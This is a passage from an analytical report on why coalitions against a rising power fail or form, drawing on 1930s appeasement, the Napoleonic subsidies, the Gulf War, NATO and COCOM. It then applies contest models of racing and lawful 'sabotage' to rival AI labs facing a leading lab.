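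Savic and Shirkey call the Nazi-Soviet pact bandwagoning, while Christensen and Snyder treat Stalin as a buck-passer. Both descriptions fit, because Stalin took a share of the gains and left others to fight. Georgi Dimitrov, who ran the international communist organisation from Moscow, wrote in his diary that Stalin told him on September 7, 1939 that he had no objection to the two capitalist camps fighting hard and weakening each other. The plan depended on a long war in the west, but France fell in six weeks in 1940.

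Germany invaded Poland on September 1. Britain and France declared war two days later but did little to help Poland. In May Gamelin had promised the Poles a major offensive starting on the fifteenth day after mobilisation. French troops advanced a few miles into the Saar, stopped, and withdrew in October.

### What separates the explanations

Scholars have explained this record in at least five ways. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that Britain and France chose defensive forces to pass the burden of fighting Germany to their allies. Christensen and Snyder build on his argument and quote his remark that leaving an ally "a little bit in the lurch" did not seem very risky to governments that trusted in defence.

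In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that British policy was mainly an attempt to gain time. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat, expected war, and thought that the balance of power had tipped towards Germany by 1936 but that rearmament would tip it back by the end of the decade. Ripsman and Levy had asked in 2007 why Britain and France never launched a preventive war, and Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) continued the argument in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s*. Savic and Shirkey also emphasise delay, but put more weight on uncertainty about each side's strength.

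The other two explanations are more political than strategic. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021), Haas argues that whether ideological enemies unite against a common threat depends on how far apart their ideologies are and how vulnerable each regime is to ideological change at home. In a 2003 article, he had already used ideology to explain British and French alliance choices. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), Randall Schweller blames divisions among leaders and in society, which leave a government unable to agree on a costly response even to an obvious danger.

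Much of the famous evidence fits nearly all of these explanations. A government that overestimates Germany may be honestly mistaken, looking for an excuse, or too divided at home to want an accurate estimate. The French army's defensive posture left the fighting in the east to Poland and Czechoslovakia, as Posen would expect, but a poor country with bitter memories of the trenches would also have chosen it. Flandin's suggestion that Britain take the lead is no more decisive. Other facts do help distinguish between the explanations.

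Britain tried to hold France back, whereas a government passing the buck to France would have been glad to see it fight. Eden worried in 1936 that France would overreact, and in 1938 Halifax feared that France would defend Czechoslovakia and force Britain to join in. This fits the view that Britain was buying time, since ministers were worried about when war would come. It also resembles the other failure Waltz described, because they were afraid of being chained to a reckless ally. Buck-passing appears here only in a different form, in the hope of some in London that Germany would exhaust itself against the Soviet Union.

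Britain's military spending, however, suggests that it was free-riding on France on land. In 1938 it was prepared to send two divisions to France, half the force it first sent in 1914. It put its money into the air force and home air defence instead. A fighter squadron in Kent primarily protects British cities, whereas a division in France contributes to the common effort on land. A government that was only buying time would presumably have used some of that time to build the army it would eventually need.

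British leaders may have put the air force first because they thought bombers would decide the next war. In 1937 the head of Fighter Command said that the bombing of London could bring defeat within a fortnight. If British leaders believed this, they had reason to put the air force first whether or not they were buck-passing, so the choice is weaker evidence that they were.

Events in 1939 roughly test what France would do if Britain promised to march, the question posed at the start of this report. In February Britain agreed to prepare a real army for the continent, and in April it introduced conscription. France matched the British guarantees, mobilised and declared war. A free-riding France would have done less, so this supports the view that France before 1939 was mainly afraid of fighting alone. The test is not clean, because Hitler's seizure of Prague changed French and British minds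 at the same time, and because France, after declaring war, stayed behind the Maginot Line while Poland fell.

A plan to buy time does not easily explain Britain's own change of policy. Savic and Shirkey note that Britain narrowed the gap in the air between 1938 and 1939, but that the overall military balance moved further in Germany's favour. The allies had also lost the Czechoslovak army by delaying. If British leaders had been waiting only for better odds, March 1939 was a strange time to stop, although they cared most about the balance in the air, which had improved.

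The occupation of Prague settled a doubt about Hitler's aims, and policy changed within weeks. Savic and Shirkey argue that uncertainty about intentions played only a small role, because French and British leaders recognised the threat early. But they also say that Germany's essentially unlimited aims were not clear until the spring of 1939. Leaders already knew that Germany was dangerous, but learning that it would not stop seems to have mattered a lot.

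Ideology explains little about 1936, when hardly anyone in Paris was proposing a war with Soviet help, but it explains more about 1939. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that March that he profoundly distrusted the Soviet Union, but in the same letter he doubted that its army could sustain an attack. That doubt had some basis, since three of Stalin's five marshals had recently died in his purge of the army. Chamberlain's domestic opponents had the same evidence about the army and wanted the alliance. Narizny, in *The Political Economy of Alignment*, finds that British parties consistently took opposite positions on ties with the European powers before both world wars, which he traces to the economic interests behind them. If military facts alone had driven the choice, the parties should have differed less. Winston Churchill is evidence against the ideological explanation, because he was as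 fierce an anti-communist as anyone in parliament and argued loudly for the Soviet alliance.

The pact also shows that ideological hostility did not stop Stalin from dealing with Hitler. That hostility may have led Britain and France to demand more in return for an alliance. But the proposal failed in August because the Poles feared Soviet troops, and they would have feared a tsarist army too.

Domestic politics can explain almost everything, which is a weakness as well as a strength. French governments were short-lived, strikes hampered industry, and each war scare set off a financial panic. *When states appease* argues that Chamberlain had strong electoral and partisan reasons to spend money at home, and that appeasement let him reconcile these with the need for security. Savic and Shirkey add that the British and French governments both put off rearming until after elections in 1936. France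 voted that spring, but Britain had held its general election in November 1935, so the claim cannot be right for Britain. Domestic politics best explains the speed of rearmament, which money and votes directly affected. It explains the sudden firmness of 1939 less well, unless the German occupation of Prague united the public as well as the cabinet.

On balance, the wish to buy time best explains British diplomacy up to Munich, and fear of fighting alone best explains French policy. Buck-passing describes British army policy and Stalin's pact with Hitler better than it describes the famous failures to restrain Germany in 1936 and 1938.

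### The League and the arms budgets

The League of Nations was supposed to solve this problem. Its members promised to protect one another against aggression, a public good that all of them would have supplied and enjoyed. But it had more than 50 members, most with little at stake in any one dispute, and Olson expected such groups to fail. Britain and France would have had to do most of the enforcing, and by 1936 neither wanted to.

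In *Pro Bono Publico?*, Eloranta (2017) tested whether interwar military spending followed the logic of a public good. He used data from 1920 to 1938 on 17 countries that together accounted for 87.7% of the world's military spending in 1929. He concludes that having armed allies did not lead members of interwar alliances to spend less. Military spending was an impure public good because it also provided private benefits to the states and interest groups that wanted it. Growing threats from dictatorships pushed spending up, and democracies tended to spend less and respond slowly.

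This fits poorly with a simple account of buck-passing, in which states relying on British and French arms should have cut their own. In his data they generally did not. But the test provides only weak evidence. His measure of British and French strength combines soldiers with naval tonnage and leaves out aircraft, which worried both governments most. The 11 European states he treats as a possible alliance include Sweden and Switzerland, which had no alliance with Britain or France to rely on. Military spending also does not show whether an army will be sent to help another state. France spent more every year after 1936 and still had no force that could help Czechoslovakia.

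Eloranta also measures how evenly power was spread among the major states. If *S*<sub>i</sub> is state i's share of their combined resources and *N* is the number of states, the concentration of power is

√[(Σ*S*<sub>i</sub>² − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)]

The concentration index is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if a single state has everything. Three states with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% score about 0.26. Military resources became more evenly spread in the 1920s, while total resources hardly did, largely because the United States kept forces far smaller than its economy could support. Eloranta thinks the more even spread of military resources helped to destabilise the 1930s, which fits Waltz's view that balancing works less well when there are more powers.

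By his revised measure, the Soviet Union had the largest total resources in 1938, though he warns that the Soviet figures may be the least reliable in the set. If he is even roughly right, the Soviet Union had more to contribute than any other threatened country, yet Poland refused its help and Chamberlain distrusted it.

### Would early action have worked?

Any answer is counterfactual, and the record can only make some answers more likely than others. The traditional view, published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1955), is that the Rhineland was perhaps the last important chance to check Nazi aggression with relatively little effort. Sakwa, in *The Franco-Polish Alliance and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland*, also notes that people have considered it a missed opportunity to stop Hitler.

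The German force that entered the Rhineland in 1936 was small, and Germany was too short of equipment to mobilise fully. But *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936* calls it a legend that the Germans would have left if France had marched, as the traditional view usually assumes. According to this reassessment, the German army never received an order to withdraw if France reacted strongly, and its generals were not reluctant, having wanted to reoccupy the zone since the end of 1933. If that is correct, France would have had to fight, probably with success at first, because Germany could not have reinforced its troops properly.

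The consequences of driving the Germans out of the Rhineland are much less clear. France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, in 1923 to collect reparations. The occupation was expensive and strained relations with Britain, and the troops left in 1925. Retaking the Rhineland would not have reduced Germany's population or destroyed its factories, so France would have had to stay or be ready to return. A forced withdrawal might also have humiliated Hitler badly enough to bring him down, but nobody knows, and the French government could not have known in 1936.

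The case for fighting in 1938 is stronger in military terms and weaker in political ones. Czechoslovakia had forts and a good army, Germany's western defences were mostly unbuilt, and a few German officers were planning to arrest Hitler if he ordered the invasion. But a successful defence needed France to attack within weeks, which its army had neither planned nor wanted to do, and Poland not to join Germany's side. France would have needed a different army, not just different estimates, and it would have had to start building that army several years earlier.

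By September 1939 the French army outnumbered the German forces facing it. General Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, testified at Nuremberg that Germany escaped collapse that month only because about 110 French and British divisions did nothing against 23 German ones. Jodl was a defendant, so he is not an ideal witness, and most of the British divisions he counted had not yet reached France. Still, the German army was busy in Poland, and the attack that Gamelin had promised would have met little more than a thin screen of troops. Of the three chances to stop Germany, this one required the least foresight, because Britain and France had already declared war, yet they waited while Poland fought.

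## Coalitions that did form and what made them form

The 1930s are famous because the coalition against Germany formed so late. That makes the decade useful for studying how balancing fails, but a poor basis for estimating how often it fails. Suppose that over several centuries 40 rising powers alarm their neighbours. In 30 cases the neighbours unite early and little happens, and in 10 they unite late or never and a great war follows. If historians write at length about 8 of the 10 wars and only 3 of the 30 quiet cases, then failures make up 73% of the well-known cases but only 25% of all cases.

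There is also a bias in the other direction, because most theories of balancing come from Europe. The usual view, summarised in Oxford University Press (2019), is that balancing there has defeated attempts at lasting domination for a thousand years. Where balancing failed completely, one state absorbed the rest, and scholars of international politics have mostly left those cases to historians of empires.

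### How often states balance

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reported eight case studies that cover more than 2,000 years of politics, mostly outside modern Europe. They include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification in 221 BCE, the Americas before 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The findings contradict any theory in which systems of states tend towards balance.

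In *The Balance of Power in World History*, a book from the same project, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system. Balancing can take the form of alliances, other substantial cooperation, arming, or copying the leading state's methods. They class a state that joins the strongest power against a local rival as bandwagoning, however dangerous the rival. Because one state came to dominate "over and over again" in their cases, they also asked whether states had tried to balance and lost.

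In 853 BCE a coalition of about a dozen kings, led by the ruler of Damascus, fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria. They apparently stopped it, since the Assyrian king had to come back several times. By 732 Assyria had conquered Damascus. According to the Bible, the king of Judah had paid Assyria to attack his neighbours. In China, the kingdom of Qi stayed out of the final wars while Qin conquered the other states one by one, and Qin then took Qi in 221 BCE. Chinese tradition holds that Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister.

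Bribery of this kind is one of several reasons Kaufman and colleagues give for expecting coalitions to fail. A state seeking domination needs to buy off only a few of its opponents. The threatened states may also be unsure which of their stronger neighbours is the real danger, and opposing one can help another. Conquest strengthens a conqueror that can govern what it takes. Ancient rulers learned to govern conquered territory better, and each improvement made it easier for one state to become much stronger than the rest.

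The eight cases might be unrepresentative, since Assyria, Rome and Qin are known chiefly for having won. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also tested their claims against a database covering most of known international history. A harder problem is how far findings about ancient states apply to states whose wealth comes from industry and trade.

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) examines whether the great powers of the last five centuries formed alliances against the strongest among them. It does not count states that armed alone. Alliances against a state threatening to dominate Europe were frequent, but alliances against the leading power in the worldwide competition at sea were much less so. As naval strength became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson think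 this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

| | Kaufman and colleagues | Levy and Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when | Eight systems, mostly before modern times or outside Europe | Great powers since about 1500 |
| What counts as balancing | Alliances, cooperation, arming and imitation aimed at a potential dominator | Alliances against the leading power |
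| Finding | Domination by one state was common | Balancing was frequent in Europe, much rarer at sea |

Whether a coalition counts as balancing depends a good deal on the definition. The United States was the strongest state in the world when it helped to found NATO in 1949, so on a strict reading of Kaufman's rule it was not balancing, unless Europe counts as a separate system. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and found that realists, Waltz's school, increasingly disagreed about what balancing is. He still thought the evidence against balance as the normal condition was strong. In a summary of the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), he allowed that a weak version of the theory might survive if it stopped claiming that the pressures Waltz described would produce a balance.

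By Levy and Thompson's measure, the 1930s were not a failure of balancing, since an overwhelming coalition did fight Germany in the end. In an earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they reported that European great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not against leading land powers that were weaker. Germany in 1936 was still rearming and nowhere near dominating Europe, so inaction at that stage was normal. The consequences were unusually severe because Germany went from weak to dominant in about four years.

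Europe also had help that other systems lacked. The German historian Ludwig Dehio argued that its balance of power survived because powers from outside the core, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly intervened. Both were needed to defeat Hitler. Threatened actors with no such outsider to call on are in a worse position than the European record suggests.

### A leader who pays most

In the spending model, the state with the largest stake contributes most of the effort because it gains from doing so even if nobody helps. It can do better by moving first. Suppose stopping R takes a total effort of 8, and success is worth 6 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. If A irrevocably commits 5.5, B knows what A will do and can either contribute 2.5 for a benefit of 3 or contribute nothing and get nothing. A could even commit just over 5, leaving B to contribute just under 3.

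Athens played this part when Persia invaded Greece in 480 BCE. Herodotus, the Greek historian, counts 378 warships on the Greek side at the battle of Salamis, 180 of them Athenian. Most Greek cities contributed nothing. Argos stayed neutral and Thebes went over to the Persians. Corcyra, modern Corfu, manned 60 ships but kept them off the southern coast until it knew who had won, then blamed the wind for their absence. A minority of cities was enough, partly because Athens had made it clear that it would commit everything it had to fighting at sea.

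Athens also had to give up its claim to command because the other allies refused to serve under an Athenian. Command went to Sparta, which had brought 16 ships. A state that contributes nearly half of a coalition's resources may expect to command it, but smaller partners have reason to fear that.

Their fear proved justified. After the war Athens led a new league against Persia, in which most members paid money instead of supplying ships. When Naxos tried to leave, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. By 454 BC Athens had moved the common treasury to its own city, and within a generation Sparta and its allies were at war with Athens. The device works by letting one member grow much stronger than the others, which recreates the commitment problem with the protector in R's place.

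A state that is able to lead a coalition also has to be willing to do so. In the 1930s no threatened state was both. Americans are divided over whether to lead, and Defense Priorities reports that advocates of restraint regard the pursuit of global dominance as self-defeating, because it overextends the United States and provokes other states to balance against it.

### Paying others to fight

A threatened state that is rich but badly placed to fight can pay a better-placed state to do so. Suppose that stopping R would cost A 10, but A expects to lose only 9.45 by waiting, because it sees a 30% chance that someone else will stop R. A therefore waits. C, across the sea, would lose 6.75 if nobody acted. C can get A to act by paying it slightly more than 0.55, and would gain from paying anything up to 6.75. Many payments would therefore suit both states, but they may quarrel over the amount,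 since A will want close to 6.75 and can get it by looking reluctant.

During the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France, Britain had the strongest navy and the best credit in Europe but a small army. It gave its allies about £65.8 million in subsidies between 1793 and 1816, and the later treaties tied the money to the number of soldiers an ally supplied.

| Agreement | British payment | Troops promised |
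|---|---|---|
| With Russia, April 1805 | £1.25 million a year for each 100,000 men | Depended on the allies who joined |
| With Prussia, June 1813 | £666,666 for the rest of the year | 80,000 |
| With Russia, June 1813 | £1,333,334 for the rest of the year | 160,000 |
| Treaty of Chaumont, March 1814 | £5 million for the year, shared by Austria, Prussia and Russia | 150,000 from each |

Early payments did not always get allies to fight. In 1794 Britain and the Dutch agreed to pay Prussia £50,000 a month to field 62,400 men against France. Prussia did little with them, since it cared more about its share of Poland. Britain stopped paying that autumn, and Prussia made peace with France the following spring.

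British money was available throughout 1805 to 1809, but it did not get Austria, Prussia and Russia to fight Napoleon together. Napoleon could offer inducements too. In 1805 Austria and Russia fought him while Prussia hesitated. After he defeated them at Austerlitz, he gave Prussia the German state of Hanover, which belonged to the king of Britain. Prussia fought and lost in 1806, when Austria stayed neutral. Austria fought and lost in 1809, when Prussia was neutral and Russia was nominally on Napoleon's side.

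The destruction of Napoleon's army in Russia in 1812 made the coalition against him possible. Prussia and Russia signed their alliance at Kalisz in February 1813, four months before the subsidy treaties with Britain. The subsidies therefore cannot have made them decide to fight, and the years before 1812 are good evidence that subsidies could not create a coalition. They probably did keep the Prussian and Russian armies in the field, because Prussia was nearly bankrupt. Separate peaces had ended several earlier coalitions, and the Treaty of Chaumont bound all four allies not to make one.

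In the Gulf War of 1990–91, states reluctant to fight helped pay for those that were willing. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and seemed to threaten Saudi Arabia. The United States sent more than 500,000 troops, about 70% of the coalition's total, and asked other countries to pay. The American government put the extra cost of the war at about $61 billion and received pledges of about $54 billion towards it.

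| Contributor | Pledged to the United States, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 16.8 |
| Kuwait | 16.1 |
| Japan | 10.0 |
| Germany | 6.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 0.4 |

The three Gulf monarchies paid more than two thirds of the total, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory would predict, since they had the most to lose. Japan and Germany, whose constitutions were widely thought to rule out sending troops, had less obvious reasons to pay. Japan first offered $1 billion. In September 1990 the US House of Representatives voted to start withdrawing troops from Japan unless it paid the whole cost of keeping them there, and Japan raised its offer to $4 billion within days. The increase was a side payment extracted by a threat, so it belongs partly with the penalties below.

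Besides collecting money from other states, the United States cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt, and Egypt sent one of the largest Arab contingents. But the United States had decided to act before most of the money was promised. The Gulf War therefore shows that side payments can spread the cost once a state has agreed to lead, but it doesn't show that they can persuade a state to lead. It was also an easy case. Iraq's economy was tiny compared with the coalition's, and Iraq had already invaded a neighbor, so other states did not need to be convinced that the threat was real.

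### Pledges that bind only if others join

A government that fears acting alone needs company more than money, and a conditional pledge can provide it.

Take the three states of which two must act, where acting costs a quarter of the benefit. Without conditions, states that each think the others less than 15% likely to act drift into complete inaction. Now let each state sign a pledge that binds only if at least one other state signs. Signing is now harmless if nobody else does. It gains *b* − *c* if exactly one other state signs, because the coalition would have failed without it. It loses *c* if both others sign, because the coalition would have succeeded anyway. If each of the others signs with probability *p*, a state is indifferent when

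2*p*(1 − *p*)(*b* − *c*) = *p*²*c*

At a cost ratio of 0.25, this gives *p* = 86%, and the coalition forms 94% of the time, which is hardly better than the good outcome without conditions. But the conditions remove the trap. Signing is now the better choice at any *p* between zero and 86%, so even a little confidence grows.

The pledge helps most when the cost of acting is high. With a cost of 30 and a benefit of 50, the only symmetric outcome without conditions is that no state acts. With conditions, each state signs with probability 57% and the coalition forms 61% of the time. The remaining failures come from free-riding, since a state that expects both others to sign would rather not sign.

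A pledge that binds only when all three states sign also removes the gain from holding back, because every signature is decisive. The disadvantage is that a single state can block the pledge if it does not care about R or if R has bribed it.

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 falls between these extremes. Under Article 11, it would take effect once a majority of its twelve signatories had ratified it, including Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United States. No small European state therefore had to oppose the Soviet Union before the United States had joined, and Portugal or Iceland could not hold up the alliance. The drafters had in effect specified a minimal coalition, though the inclusion of Luxembourg suggests that diplomacy mattered as well as strength.

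The treaty banning nuclear tests shows how requiring too many states to ratify an agreement can stall it. Governments adopted the treaty in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Several of them, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, have not done so.

All of this assumes that a pledge binds once its condition is met. Threatened states have no court to enforce it, and even NATO's members promised only such action as each "deems necessary" if an ally is attacked. A badly designed condition can also make matters worse. In 1938 the Soviet Union had to help Czechoslovakia only if France did so first, which gave Stalin an excuse to stay out when France did not help.

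### Penalties for staying out

The simplest way to deter free-riding is to penalize it. If each coalition member gives up 30 to stop R, outsiders who still enjoy the benefit are 30 better off than members. A penalty of 31 leaves them 1 worse off. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked partly in this way. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining protected a country's access to the market, and nearly every country has joined.

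Coalitions against a dangerous state have also used cruder methods, such as punishing governments that refuse to support them. In November 1990, Yemen voted against the United Nations resolution that authorised force against Iraq. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that this would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and Washington stopped its aid of about $70 million a year. Saudi Arabia had already withdrawn the privileges of Yemeni workers, and hundreds of thousands of them had to go home. The aid cut came too late to change Yemen's position, so if it had any effect, it was on other governments that were watching.

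Punishing free-riders is itself a collective-action problem, because each member of the coalition would like the outsider punished but would prefer another member to do it. The Montreal Protocol mostly avoids this because its members' chemical firms gain when outsiders lose access to the market. Otherwise the job falls to the leader, if there is one, and a leader that punishes free-riders is also moving toward empire, as Athens was when it forced Naxos back into the Delian League.

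Punishing a strong state that refuses to cooperate can be ruinous. Napoleon tried to defeat Britain by closing all of Europe to its trade, but any country that kept trading with Britain weakened the embargo. Russia, whose landowners depended on selling grain and timber to Britain, stopped cooperating at the end of 1810. Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 largely to force it back into the embargo, and lost most of his army of around half a million men.

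### COCOM: restraint by withholding supply

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as COCOM, is the main precedent for holding back a rival power by restricting exports to it. The United States and its main western European allies set it up in late 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no treaty and worked from a small office in Paris. For years its members did not officially admit that it existed.

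Members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with a military use. Any member could veto another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc. The veto was a good answer to the weakest-link problem. A French firm that gave up a computer contract wanted to know that a British firm would not take it, and a rule that applied to both gave some assurance.

But members also needed unanimity to add an item to the lists, so the embargo could never be stricter than the least worried member would accept. After Stalin's death, Britain pressed for shorter lists, and in 1954 members cut them heavily, though Washington had wanted to keep them long. After the Korean War began, members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain announced in 1957 that it would stop doing so, and other members soon followed. No member could veto such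 a change, because each government enforced the rules under its own law.

The United States used the other devices to hold the arrangement together. In COCOM's first years western Europe depended on American aid, and the Battle Act of 1951 required Washington to cut off aid to countries that knowingly sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents regularly used their power to grant exceptions, because cutting off an ally's aid would have damaged the alliance more than the sale. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments ordered their firms to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within months. American commitment to the embargo was also uneven, and in the late 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member.

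In the best-known breach, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine delivered large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard between 1982 and 1984. The shipyard could use them to make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian state firm Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had described the machines on its export application as a simpler model that it was allowed to sell. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denial until the Americans pressed them with further evidence. Norwegian police later found that firms from several other member countries had also sold controlled machine tools. The American Congress punished both companies in 1988 by barring them from some American business for three years.

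It is not clear how much the machines helped quiet Soviet submarines, which had been getting quieter since before the first delivery. John Walker, an American naval officer who had been spying for Moscow since the late 1960s, had also told the Soviet navy how easily its submarines could be heard. Still, the case shows that the embargo was violated for years before anyone noticed.

The same difficulty applies to COCOM's overall effect, because nobody can observe a Soviet Union with free access to Western technology. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, when the embargo was near its tightest, and launched the first satellite in 1957, so the controls did not stop projects that it was determined to complete and could complete with its own scientists. It lagged in computers, however, where the government chose in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 range and the first copies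 appeared in the early 1970s, about seven years after the originals.

It is uncertain how much of this lag COCOM caused, since central planning was itself bad at turning inventions into reliable mass production. The strongest evidence that the controls hurt comes from Soviet efforts to get round them. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents describing a very large programme for acquiring Western technology, legally and by theft. The Soviet government is unlikely to have run such a programme if the embargo was harmless. The documents also show how much technology got through despite the controls.

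The COCOM embargo probably made Soviet military technology arrive later and cost more, especially in electronics, where the Soviet Union needed a whole industry rather than a single machine. The embargo lasted more than forty years despite constant disagreement among its members, a better record than most coalitions have, partly because they shared an enemy. They dissolved COCOM in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gives no member a veto over another's sales, which is one reason present-day controls on chips have depended on separate agreements among a few suppliers.

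### Which device repairs which failure

| Device | Free-riding | Fear of acting alone | Disagreement about the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who pays most | Works around it, since the leader acts anyway | Helps a lot if the leader cannot back out | Helps little |
| Side payments | Helps if the payer can check what it gets | Helps little | Lowers the price of being wrong |
| Conditional pledges | Help only if every signature is decisive | Remove most of it | Do not help |
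| Penalties | Help if someone will impose them | Help if they fall on all outsiders | Produce compliance without conviction |

A remedy for the wrong problem can waste a lot of money. British subsidies could not get Austria and Prussia to fight together in 1806 or 1809 because each mainly feared defeat before the other moved. A conditional pledge would have suited them better. Money would not have suited France in 1936 either. France wanted a British army, which is why Britain's 1939 promise to build one mattered so much.

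None of the four devices does much for governments that honestly disagree about whether R is dangerous. In the cases here, R usually settled the question by its own actions, as Hitler did by occupying Prague and Iraq did by invading Kuwait. Austria found a way to settle it sooner. In June 1813 it promised Russia and Prussia that it would join them if Napoleon refused a short list of terms, moderate enough that a ruler content with a strong France could have accepted them. He let the deadline pass on August 10, and Austria declared war within two days. Such a test needs terms that a harmless power would accept and a hostile one would refuse, and it has to come while the threatened states can still act on the answer. Austria could do so only because Napoleon had lost an army in Russia the year before.

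## Rival AI labs and a leading lab

When the rising power is an AI company, its competitors are the threatened actors. Like A, B and C, each would gain if someone else held the leader back. But unlike R's neighbours, a competitor also has a chance of winning the race, which affects how it spends its next dollar.

### Running faster or pulling the leader back

Economists model such races as contests, in which players spend resources they cannot recover to win a prize. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, separates productive effort, which raises a player's own chance of winning, from sabotage, which raises it by weakening a rival. Sabotage in this sense can be legal, as negative election advertising is, and would include lobbying for a rule that only the leader has to obey.

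Suppose a leading lab of strength *s* faces *m* followers of strength 1, and each lab's chance of winning a prize *V* is its share of the total strength. A follower wins with probability 1/(*s* + *m*). Taking a small unit of strength off the leader is worth *V*/(*s* + *m*)² to the follower that does it, and exactly as much to every other follower. Adding the same unit to its own strength is worth (*s* + *m* − 1) times as much, and the follower keeps that gain for itself. With *s* = 4 and *V* = 100:

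| | 2 followers | 5 followers |
|---|---|---|
| A follower's chance of winning | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Its gain per unit taken off the leader | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Its gain per unit added to itself | 13.9 | 9.9 |
| Its gain if every follower takes a unit off the leader | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Its gain if every follower adds a unit to itself | 11.1 | 4.9 |

With two followers, either one would be tempted to pull the leader back only if that took a fifth as much effort as running faster. With five followers, it would have to take an eighth as much. Yet the five would do better if they all pulled the leader back than if they all ran, because their gains from running partly cancel out. This holds whenever *m* is larger than *s*. Each of the five still prefers to run, whatever the others do.

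A follower may also fear what the leader would do after winning, so suppose each follower loses an extra *L* if the leader wins. Reducing the leader by a unit is then worth (*V* + *mL*)/(*s* + *m*)² to a follower, and adding a unit to itself is worth ((*s* + *m* − 1)*V* + *sL*)/(*s* + *m*)². With two followers, running is better however large *L* is, because a stronger follower also makes the leader less likely to win. With five, pulling the leader back is better only if *L* is more than seven times *V*. Fear of the leader is therefore a weak reason to restrain it, at least for a lab that thinks it could win.

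The arithmetic assumes both kinds of unit cost about the same. It also leaves out any danger from the race itself, such as an accident that harms everyone, which would count against racing.

### Few rivals, and one obvious target

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because weakening one contestant is a public good for all its rivals. In one of Amegashie's models, nobody sabotages once there are enough contestants. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so the number of companies alone does not rule out sabotage.

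In the formula above, a follower gains the same amount by taking one unit of strength from any rival, because only the total matters. But if sabotage destroys a given share of the victim's strength, the leader becomes the main target, because a tenth of 4 is more than a tenth of 1. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, reaches the same conclusion another way. In his model, the contestant with the highest output wins, and luck plays a part. A contestant has to beat everybody to win and will probably beat the weak rivals anyway, so weakening the strongest one helps most. In a special case, sabotage gives every contestant the same chance of winning. The strongest contestants may then decide not to take part.

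Münster notes that in an earlier model by Kong-Pin Chen, the contestant with the highest expected output does not always suffer the most sabotage. In contests between teams, a team may do best by attacking its opponent's weakest members. Still, in their survey *Sabotage in contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) conclude that most sabotage is aimed at the ablest contestant.

The field evidence comes mainly from sport. Amegashie describes a study of 1,422 judo bouts before and after a 2009 rule change that made it easier to spoil an opponent's attack. Spoiling became much more common, and weaker fighters used it more, mostly against stronger ones. Because a judo bout has only two fighters, no third party shares the benefit, so the study is good evidence about who attacks whom but can't show whether one of several followers will volunteer to act against the leader. A study of 9,646 British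 horse races found more interference in handicap races, where horses carry extra weights that bring them closer together. If that carries over to AI labs, a tight race is more dangerous than one with a runaway leader.

### What a trailing lab can lawfully do

A trailing lab can race, join the leader, agree with its rivals on common limits, or ask governments to act. Interference by states is a separate matter.

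In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Under the Charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A lab that keeps such a promise gives up its own chance of winning and removes one source of pressure on the leader to hurry. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close and value-aligned, and a lab that has spent billions on a race it is losing has a strong incentive to decide that the winner's values fall short. When Anthropic's chief executive called for restraint in September 2026, OpenAI matched one of his pledges and carried on competing.

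In the contest model, common limits look much more attractive than a lone slowdown. If all labs halve their strength, each lab's chance of winning stays the same. If only the leader does, its chance against two followers falls from 67% to 50%.

The labs would still disagree about the kind of limit. A ceiling of 3 on anyone's strength would lower the leader's chance to 60% and leave the followers free to grow, so followers should favor ceilings. A leader should prefer rules that slow everyone proportionally, which would protect its lead.

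### What competition law allows

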